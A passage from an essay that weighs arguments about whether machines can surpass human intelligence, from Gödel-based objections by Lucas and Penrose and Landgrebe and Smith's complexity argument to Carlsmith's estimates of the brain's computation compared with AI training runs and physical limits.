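Chollet grants that machines will have many advantages besides intelligence, including greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he argues that these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

Alex Towell, a blogger who accepts that people are close to the bound on sample efficiency, thinks this answer is the weakest point in the argument. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell distinguishes storing things from relating them to each other. A notebook can hold 500 quantities, but its owner can still think about only about seven at a time, because working memory is limited. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to pick seven quantities out of 500, and looking at them all would take 47 million years at one group a second.

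She might also look at every group and find nothing. Suppose eight switches control a lamp, which is lit whenever an odd number of them are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any seven doesn't help her predict whether the lamp is lit, because the eighth can always reverse the result. Towell says people can't see patterns of this sort even with perfect external storage.

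That claim is too strong. Once somebody tells her the rule for the lamp, she can apply it with almost no working memory by going along the row and keeping track of odd or even. Statisticians routinely calculate with thousands of variables that they couldn't hold in mind. But notes can't replace the first step of noticing the rule, when someone has to have enough of the pieces in mind to guess it. They also can't help much if the rule has no short form.

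Towell's real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a long chain of units, and its shape depends on interactions among a great many of them at once. Researchers worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers and the other tools of chemistry and biology, but made far less progress than AlphaFold did. A defender of Chollet could say that AlphaFold is one of people's tools because people built it. But Smith takes Chollet to mean groups of people with the computing tools they had before AI, and on that reading protein folding is a good counterexample.

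AlphaFold may have found what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or pass on. He argues that adding more people doesn't help much, because each of them has to spot a piece of the pattern alone and then compress it into words for the others. His own example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind it, with little success, and then large language models learned to write fluently even though no one had found them.

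Language is weaker evidence than Smith wants, since people had been speaking fluently all along. People can clearly absorb a cloud law, even if they can't write it down, when evolution has prepared their brains for it and they practice it in childhood. Proteins are a better example because evolution gave us no intuition for them. Nobody knows how many other parts of nature are like proteins. Smith hopes that economics and turbulence might be, but he presents this only as a possibility.

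Towell also uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that the human ball must be flat in the directions evolution never tested. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because most of the problems it covers have no pattern to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues' appeal to the theorem fails for the same reason. MIRI made this objection in 2017, when Chollet cited the theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist.

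The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI advances until it passes us. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. If they are right, we should ask how close people are to the ceiling on each task rather than in general.

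### Why most tasks may not be like chess

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the question task by task in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they say, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology, and AI adds further to what people can do.

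They conclude that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. It is hard for people with AI to lose this comparison, because any improvement in the machine also improves the team that includes it. Yet the same writers say that a human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Such a team plays as well as the program only because the person has stopped contributing.

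Narayanan and Kapoor's more substantial claim is that chess is unusual. They consider speed the most notable human limitation, but think it doesn't matter in most areas because few require long, fast calculations or very fast reactions. When a job does require such speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

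One difficulty is that "speed" can cover almost anything. A person with paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation, so every advantage a computer has over her comes down to speed and memory. AlphaFold's success was a matter of speed in this sense, though protein folding doesn't seem like a task that needs fast reactions. Speed may therefore matter in more tasks than it seems to.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay and a book in progress, Narayanan sorts the limits of human ability into three kinds and gives one example of each. Chess is his example of computational limits, where a faster or larger machine does better. The whole argument from a complex world depends on these limits of capacity.

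The task of writing itself presumably leaves little room to improve on the best human work. A clear and accurate set of instructions for assembling a wardrobe can't become ten times clearer. Readers disagree about what would make a novel or speech better, so it is hard to say what superhuman writing would be, let alone whether a machine has produced it.

Medical research is the example of knowledge limits, where nobody has the facts and thinking harder won't supply them. A trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. The essay adds that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI systems experiment freely on people and organisations. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". This is true, though a better reasoner could choose more informative trials or find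 an answer already in the data, as AlphaFold did with protein structures that laboratories had collected over many years.

### Error that nobody can remove

Prediction has an intrinsic limit that we can write down exactly. Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, because the available data do not fix the outcome. Suppose that, on everything anyone can find out beforehand, a candidate has a probability q of winning an election, and a forecaster says p. A common way to score her is to take the square of the difference between p and the result, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0, so that lower scores are better. Her average score over many such elections is

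(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can reduce the first term to zero by saying exactly q. The second term doesn't contain p, so she can't change it. If q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 averages 0.25. The forecaster who says 0.6 can improve her average by only 0.01, and it would take more than 300 independent questions like this one to distinguish that gap clearly from luck.

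Narayanan and Kapoor think many important tasks are like this. They attribute irreducible error to randomness in the phenomenon itself, and they believe human performance is already close to the limit this error sets. Smith adds a reason why a better forecaster may gain little even in a world without randomness. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow rapidly. If an error doubles every day, extending a useful forecast by ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

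But the floor depends on which data are available, and a machine may be able to use more of them. Suppose that in half the elections with q = 0.7 the candidate really has a 90 per cent chance of winning, in the other half the chance is 50 per cent, and local newspapers contain enough information to tell which is which. A forecaster who can read all the newspapers averages 0.17, below the 0.21 that was the best possible score without them. A language model could read them all in an afternoon, while a team of people might never finish. But the newspapers may not contain such information. How much useful information people leave unread is an empirical question, and the essay doesn't estimate the floor or how far human forecasters are from it.

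Narayanan and Kapoor do offer two predictions that would expose them if they were wrong:

- On forecasting, AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They mean this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for people with simple automated tools.
- On persuasion, AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

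Because of these qualifications, a machine that beats the general public at forecasting does not refute the first prediction, which compares machines with trained forecasters, ideally a team of them with some simple software. In persuasion, it isn't enough for people to tell researchers they have changed their minds, since they lose nothing by saying so. Narayanan and Kapoor are also unimpressed by an experiment in which AI models talked people into donating a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A proper test would have to set AI against skilled human persuaders and ask the targets to do something that really harms their interests, which few ethics committees would allow.

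The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation, and the claim has no deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. For example, people are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely don't happen 70 per cent of the time, and they lose patience in long conversations. If a machine won only because it was better calibrated or never got tired, its makers would call that a victory, but Narayanan and Kapoor might disagree. Researchers have since tested AI against people at both kinds of task.

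### What each argument gives away

Deutsch concedes nearly all of the practical case for machines surpassing people. He allows that a machine could think creatively, and his argument sets no limit on its speed. A machine as creative as a good physicist that thought 5,000 times faster would do a century of thinking in about a week, though it might have to wait for experiments, as the physicist would. He rejects only the claim that it could have thoughts people could never understand.

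Chollet admits that individuals fall short of the optimum and that machines will be faster and have better memories. He says people can "mostly" get these advantages from external tools, and his argument depends heavily on that qualifier because some of them have no external substitute. A notebook makes up for a limited memory, for example, but doesn't make its owner think faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they don't claim to know what will follow the world they describe. They also accept that machines far outperform people on tasks where human limitations matter enough, such as chess. They expect such tasks to be relatively few, so each additional task on which a machine far outperforms trained people with ordinary tools is evidence against their view.

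## The case that the brain does what no computer can

Some thinkers deny that a machine could even in principle do what a brain does, though Deutsch, Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor do not. Deutsch and Hassabis point out that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, but that doesn't mean a computer can do everything a brain does. If brains do something other than compute, extra memory and speed might never make up for the difference, and premise 3 would be about the wrong kind of capacity. The best-known arguments for this view start from two theorems of the 1930s.

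### What programs and formal systems cannot do

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is uncomputable. Suppose someone has written a program H that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. She could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. It runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
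2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

Now she runs D with its own text as input. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

You can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never stop. Many open questions in mathematics can be restated as whether a particular program runs forever. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first failure, will run forever if the conjecture is true.

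A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. His example was a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in the system".

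The same idea works with programs. Given a formal system F, we can write a program S that reads the text of any program and searches F's proofs for one showing that the program never stops when given its own text. S stops if it finds such a proof. Now suppose S is given its own text. If S stops, then F contains a proof that S never stops on this input. But F can also prove that S does stop, by listing the steps of the run, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, S runs forever, and F contains no proof of this, because S would have found it and stopped. The statement "S never stops when given its own text", which we can call G(F), is then true, but F cannot prove it.

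This reasoning is simple enough that F itself can prove that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which we have just seen is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute about minds depends on it.

### Lucas, Penrose and the unprovable sentence

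Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. If we write these down as rules and axioms, everything the machine could assert about arithmetic is a theorem of a formal system. If that system is consistent, the machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

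An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. She could program the machine to keep adding such sentences, but that instruction would be one of its rules, and the machine with that rule would still have a Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas answered that one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and he could then point to a sentence it can't produce.

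Even if Lucas is right, his argument barely weakens the case for machines surpassing people. He granted that machines could outdo minds in nearly every respect, and he called the question they cannot answer "niggling". He aimed to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) takes this as evidence that understanding in general is something other than computation. He expects that sensitive enough questioning would eventually show that most computers lack understanding. If so, the limit would apply to far more than a few odd sentences.

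### Knowing that one is consistent

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. The mathematician does better than F only if she knows that F is consistent. She may be confident of this for a short list of axioms, but a system that captured all her mathematical reasoning might be as complex as her brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think she could recognise such a system as consistent, and he thinks Lucas's argument fails at this point. She could be a consistent machine that cannot establish its own consistency.

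She could also be an inconsistent machine, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 0 = 1, whereas people who notice they have contradicted themselves take something back. He compared human inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions. His reply describes people fairly well, but it shows only that we try to be consistent. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense and still turned out to contain a contradiction.

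Penrose has several answers to the standard reply. He accepts that mathematicians make errors, but he is concerned with what they could establish in principle, and errors can be corrected. He also objects to the suggestion that we follow a sound algorithm too complex for us to recognise as sound, because natural selection could hardly have produced one. Such an algorithm would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which never helped our remote ancestors survive. He thinks it more likely that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. That may well be true, but it counts against computation only if this ability can't be an algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

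His most careful argument, from *Shadows of the Mind*, doesn't require the mathematician to inspect F. She supposes that F captures all her methods of proof, or "I am F" for short. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an assumption. She concludes that G(F′) is true. But F′ can't prove G(F′), even though it was meant to include everything she can work out on that supposition. She therefore can't be F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

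Chalmers considers this much stronger than the earlier versions. He faults the premise that she knows her own methods are sound, because it leads to a contradiction even without assuming that she is a machine. The contradiction comes from the sentence K, "I do not believe K". If she believed K, it would be false. She is certain that she believes nothing false, so she concludes that she doesn't believe K. But that is what K states, so she now believes K and has contradicted herself. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt, and Penrose's argument fails without that knowledge.

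Penrose replied that he applies his argument only to statements that a particular program never stops, which excludes sentences like K. He describes an imaginary reasoner that is always right about such statements and can trust itself without contradiction. He acknowledges that this reasoner is not a computer. The example therefore shows that a mind that goes beyond computation could consistently have the self-knowledge his argument needs, but not that human mathematicians have it.

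Gödel, more cautious than Lucas and Penrose, argued that either the mind cannot be mechanized or some mathematical sentences are absolutely undecidable (Koellner, 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*). Lucas and Penrose need the first option, but the theorem alone doesn't rule out the second. The philosopher John Burgess, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Orchestrated objective reduction*, reports that most logicians consider the Lucas–Penrose argument fallacious but disagree about exactly where it goes wrong.

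### A brain too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur trained in philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion by a different route in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. They believe that no machine will ever match even a crow in general cognitive performance.

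In their view, the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave. The brain is a complex system, they say, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system, so they conclude that AGI is impossible. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think it is too complex for us to use those laws to calculate what it will do.

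They give several reasons why complex systems are hard to model. Very many causes act in them at once. Such systems are also "non-ergodic", which means that averages over space and time leave out something important. Dice are ergodic, because a thousand throws of one die give about the same average as one throw each of a thousand dice. A family is non-ergodic, because what happened years ago can permanently change how its members treat each other. For the same reason, a family is "non-Markovian", which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two.

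These properties make complex systems hard to learn from data. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, explains that a statistical model, which includes every neural network, can predict well only if its training data are representative of the data it will later be applied to. This is possible, he says, for the solar system or a car, but not for an organism, the climate or the New York Stock Exchange, because their behaviour has no regular distribution to sample from. The Chernobyl power station was a simple system in this sense while it ran normally, but the power surge of 26 April 1986 made it a complex one. Smith counts every human conversation as a complex system too, since nobody can collect representative data on how one remark leads to the next.

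Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. To overcome the obstacles, they say, mathematicians would have to make discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and none are in sight. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that their argument is not a proof. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, whereas Landgrebe and Smith, on Rapaport's reading, show at most that current mathematical methods can't model the brain perfectly. He adds that a complex-systems textbook they rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

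### Matching a performance without copying the organ

Rapaport also rejects the premise that an AGI would have to emulate the brain. He thinks AI aims to match what the brain can do and needn't do it the same way, since two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different steps. A pocket calculator does the same sums as an accountant, but its designers didn't need a model of an accountant's brain. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, contains no model of a human player. A machine needn't reproduce a particular person either, because people differ a great deal and it would be enough to come within the human range.

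Landgrebe and Smith consider alternatives to emulation and reject them. Smith's 2024 paper suggests a version of the argument that doesn't depend on emulation. Whatever its design, a machine that managed a company or settled a dispute would have to deal with people, who are complex systems. If it can't predict them, the argument goes, it can't do the job.

But human managers can't predict people accurately either, and Rapaport asks why a machine should have to do better. Children also learn to talk from a small, unrepresentative sample of conversations, so unrepresentative data can't be the whole obstacle. Something about people must let them cope with it. Landgrebe and Smith point to shared knowledge, shared abilities and the speaker's own intentions. These may be important, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computer could have anything that serves the same purpose.

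They discuss game programs mainly to explain why success in games doesn't carry over to other tasks. They call the Go victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo a "stunning achievement", but think its method works only in confined settings that fixed rules determine completely. In their account, engineers gave the program carefully chosen examples and then had two algorithms play each other, and the program couldn't have found such material itself. That is a reasonable warning against generalizing from games. Still, a program that beats the best human players without emulating them shows that emulation isn't always necessary. Their argument therefore needs a reason why general tasks would require it.

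Language is a harder case for them. Rapaport quotes their book as calling mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI", and one chapter is titled "Why machines will not master human language". Yet in a 2024 paper Smith listed producing and interpreting language, along with chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI had already succeeded. He also says there that people who reach a chatbot on the phone immediately look for a way to speak to a human. He may mean that machines handle language well in some settings but fail in real conversation, but his list doesn't make that distinction.

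Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument unchanged in the second edition and also applied it to large language models such as ChatGPT, which appeared in the same week as the first edition. Smith's examples of what narrow AI will probably never do include interviewing witnesses after a serious traffic accident, interpreting medical scans to diagnose and treat patients, running a company, commanding a special forces squadron, and every task that involves creativity. Most of these examples are specific enough to test, which makes them more useful than the general claim.

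### What the physics would have to be like

For Penrose to be right, some physical process has to be uncomputable, affect the signals in the brain, and help people reason correctly. Randomness alone wouldn't be enough. A computer can use a source of random numbers too, and Lucas pointed out that a machine that proceeds at random won't look intelligent.

Penrose looks for the process in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but anyone who measures it finds only one of them. He proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state without any measurement, once the possible states differ enough in where their mass is. He and Stuart Hameroff propose that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. No algorithm could determine which state would result, and the outcome would change the strength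 of connections between neurons across a large area of the brain.

The evidence for this is thin. No experiment has shown an uncomputable process in a neuron, and physicists still don't have the physical theory Penrose needs, which he described in 1996 as "yet to be discovered". He called his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable far from conclusive. He also agreed that there is a fundamental problem in explaining how a quantum state could survive in microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next. Nobody could observe uncomputability directly, because a computer could reproduce any finite list of measurements. Physicists would have to confirm the theory in other ways and then prove from its mathematics that it is uncomputable, which is also how they judge Newton's theory to be deterministic.

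Landgrebe and Smith don't rely on new physics, so they have to explain why a computer couldn't simulate a brain using the known laws. If it can approximate those laws closely enough at the scale of neurons, it could run the simulation step by step, without any equation for the behaviour of the whole brain. Small errors would soon make the simulated brain think different thoughts from the original, so it couldn't predict what that person would think, but it could still be as intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that such errors destroy intelligence, even though real brains keep working through a good deal of disturbance. They note that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics, which is good evidence of how little of the brain anyone can model at present. The simulation might also need more computing power than any real computer could have,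 but that would make it intractable, not mathematically impossible.

Even if what the brain does is uncomputable, another kind of machine might be able to do it. If neurons use an undiscovered physical process, engineers who understood it might build devices that use it too. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated assembly of valves and relays might turn out to have a mind, though he would then have refused to call it a machine. Landgrebe and Smith reject this possibility because they think people can't engineer any intelligent complex system without being able to model it. But the brain evolved without anyone having a mathematical model of it, so it isn't obvious that engineers would need one.

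## How much a brain computes, compared with machines and with physical limits

If the brain does nothing beyond ordinary computation, researchers can ask how powerful a computer would need to be to match it. The answer bears on premises 2 and 3, because a fixed capacity is a handicap only if machines can greatly exceed it. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real-valued numbers a machine does per second. Neurons don't do arithmetic in this sense, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to match it.

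*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the fullest attempt to estimate how much computation would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He compares making this estimate to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

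### From neurons to operations

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches to other neurons. A spike that arrives at a contact point, called a synapse, makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's method is to count these arrivals and multiply by the amount of arithmetic needed to imitate each one.

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, each with between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy that spikes require. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can give higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

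The simplest model of an arriving spike is a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse is added to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, enough to cover a model in which the effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. The two ends of his range are then

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 10^17 FLOP/s.

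A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A simple version, which adds up the inputs until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the total is between 5 × 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which doesn't widen the range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the range too, but is less sure of this. The brain also uses slower chemical signals and cells other than neurons, which may be important but probably need little extra computation.

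He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from multiplying several uncertainties. Carlsmith is uncertain by a factor of ten about the number of synapses, ten about the firing rate and a hundred about the operations per spike, which makes a factor of 10,000. The rest comes from not knowing which details matter. One research group needed a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, and using such a network for every neuron would bring the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s. That may be because neurons are intricate, or only because the network is an inefficient way to imitate them. But neurons are also noisy and often duplicate each other's work,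 so a model might need fewer parts than the brain has.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the tasks its parts perform. His companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), notes that a program can classify a picture with about 10^9 operations. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He assumes that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the program uses. He also assumes that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This agrees with his other method, but he calls the assumptions "very made-up". The same approach applied to the retina gives a range from 10^12 to 10^20.

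Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. One method in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18, but it assumes every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. At one spike a second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15, close to Carlsmith's central figure.

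Copying the inner workings of a brain may take far more computation than matching its performance. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 study. They also warn that memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the main obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain. The chips have to store the state of every synapse and pass signals to each other, but memory and connections have improved much more slowly than processors. The El Capitan supercomputer does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as a leading machine of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

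### What a brain can store and what comes out of it

The brain probably stores most long-term memory in the differing strengths of its synapses. One study found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith collects other estimates as low as a quarter of a bit. At about 5 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 60 terabytes, and ten times as many synapses could hold 600 terabytes. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, so a machine has already passed the brain in storage capacity, unless the brain stores much of its information outside synaptic strengths.

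The flow of information through a person is tiny by comparison. Psychologists began measuring it in the 1950s, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts. William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of that number. Going from two options to four slowed people by as much as going from four to eight. Each doubling adds one bit of information, so people processed information at a steady rate.

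Zheng and Meister averaged such rates over activities that include speaking, reading, typing and solving Rubik's cube, and got about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English text is quite predictable. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues measured a narrower ability, selecting what to attend to, and found a rate of only 3 to 4 bits a second.

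A person's senses take in about 10^9 bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that Zheng and Meister get this number from the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye, each of which puts out about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 × 10^9. The brain discards nearly all of this information before acting.

At 10 bits a second, everything a person deliberately did or took in during the waking hours of 80 years would fit into about 2 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what her synapses could hold. So people lose track of the digits in a long multiplication because of a limit on how much information they can use at once, not a shortage of storage. In this respect, premise 2 describes the brain better than a count of its synapses would suggest.

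A brain can still think well with a low output rate. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys five bits, whether she is a beginner or the world champion. The two players differ in the computation behind the choice. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does about 10^14 operations for each bit of behaviour.

### A lifetime and a training run

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading language model of 2023. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26. The table expresses both as human lifetimes.

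| Brain's rate | Operations in 80 years | Training GPT-4 | Training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^22 | 800 lifetimes | 20,000 lifetimes |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 lifetimes | 200 lifetimes |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^26 | about 6 years | 2 lifetimes |

Months after Grok 4 appeared, the best AI systems were still failing at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The likely explanation depends on how fast the brain computes. If it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, machines had by then done thousands of human lifetimes' worth of computation and learned very inefficiently from it. If it runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4 had done only two lifetimes' worth, and too little computation could still be the reason for the failures.

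The comparison also slightly favors the brain. A newborn's brain has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the table doesn't count that process. A language model starts from random numbers, though its designers contributed a good deal. All copies of a model also share one training run, whereas each child has to learn separately.

### Power and the cost of forgetting

A brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest operational AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). That is enough to power 47 million brains. At full power, it uses as much energy in 53 seconds as a brain does in 80 years.

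Whether the brain also computes more per watt than a chip depends on the estimate of how much the brain computes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, or 10^15 per chip. One chip therefore matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, matching it takes 100 chips and up to 3,500 times the brain's power. If the brain needs only 10^13, one chip matches 100 brains at no more than 7 watts per brain, so the chip is more efficient.

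Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 reduces its two possible states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature. This is Landauer's principle. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a 20-watt brain could erase or rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second.

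If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules on each, almost 7 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An H100 uses about 240 million times the limit. An arithmetic operation normally erases more than one bit, so the true gaps are smaller. Carlsmith calculates that a perfectly efficient computer on 20 watts could do about 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 10^19 with present circuit designs. Landauer's limit is not a strict ceiling on computation, because a machine can in theory do arbitrarily long calculations while erasing very little.

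Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that Landauer's limit forces any agent with limited power to describe the world in discrete, reusable concepts, because a more complex description would overheat it. But brains and chips use so much more energy than Landauer's minimum that the limit is unlikely to be what forces them to simplify. Slow access to memory and the energy needed to send signals would force them to simplify long before Landauer's limit did.

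### Limits set by mass and size

Even if engineers could avoid the energy needed to erase information, quantum mechanics would still limit a computer's speed. A system with energy E can pass through only about E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter can supply at most mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. Dividing by h gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, a limit named after Hans Bremermann, who proposed it in the 1960s. A computer that approached this limit would resemble an explosion, because all its matter would have been converted into energy.

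The Bekenstein bound is the corresponding limit on storage. A sphere of radius R metres that contains m kilograms can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits. A brain-sized sphere, with a radius of 7 centimetres and a mass of 1.4 kilograms, can therefore hold at most about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Adding mass to the same space would raise the limit until the mass collapsed into a black hole. *Does a label survive the loop?* puts the limit at that point at 8 × 10^67 bits for a brain-sized surface.

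| | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 operations |
| One H100 chip | 10^15 operations |
| El Capitan | 1.7 × 10^18 operations |
| A 946-megawatt data centre filled with H100s | about 10^21 operations |
| Landauer's limit at 20 watts | 6.7 × 10^21 bits erased |
| Landauer's limit at 946 megawatts | 3 × 10^29 bits erased |
| Bremermann's limit for 1.4 kilograms | 2 × 10^50 bits |

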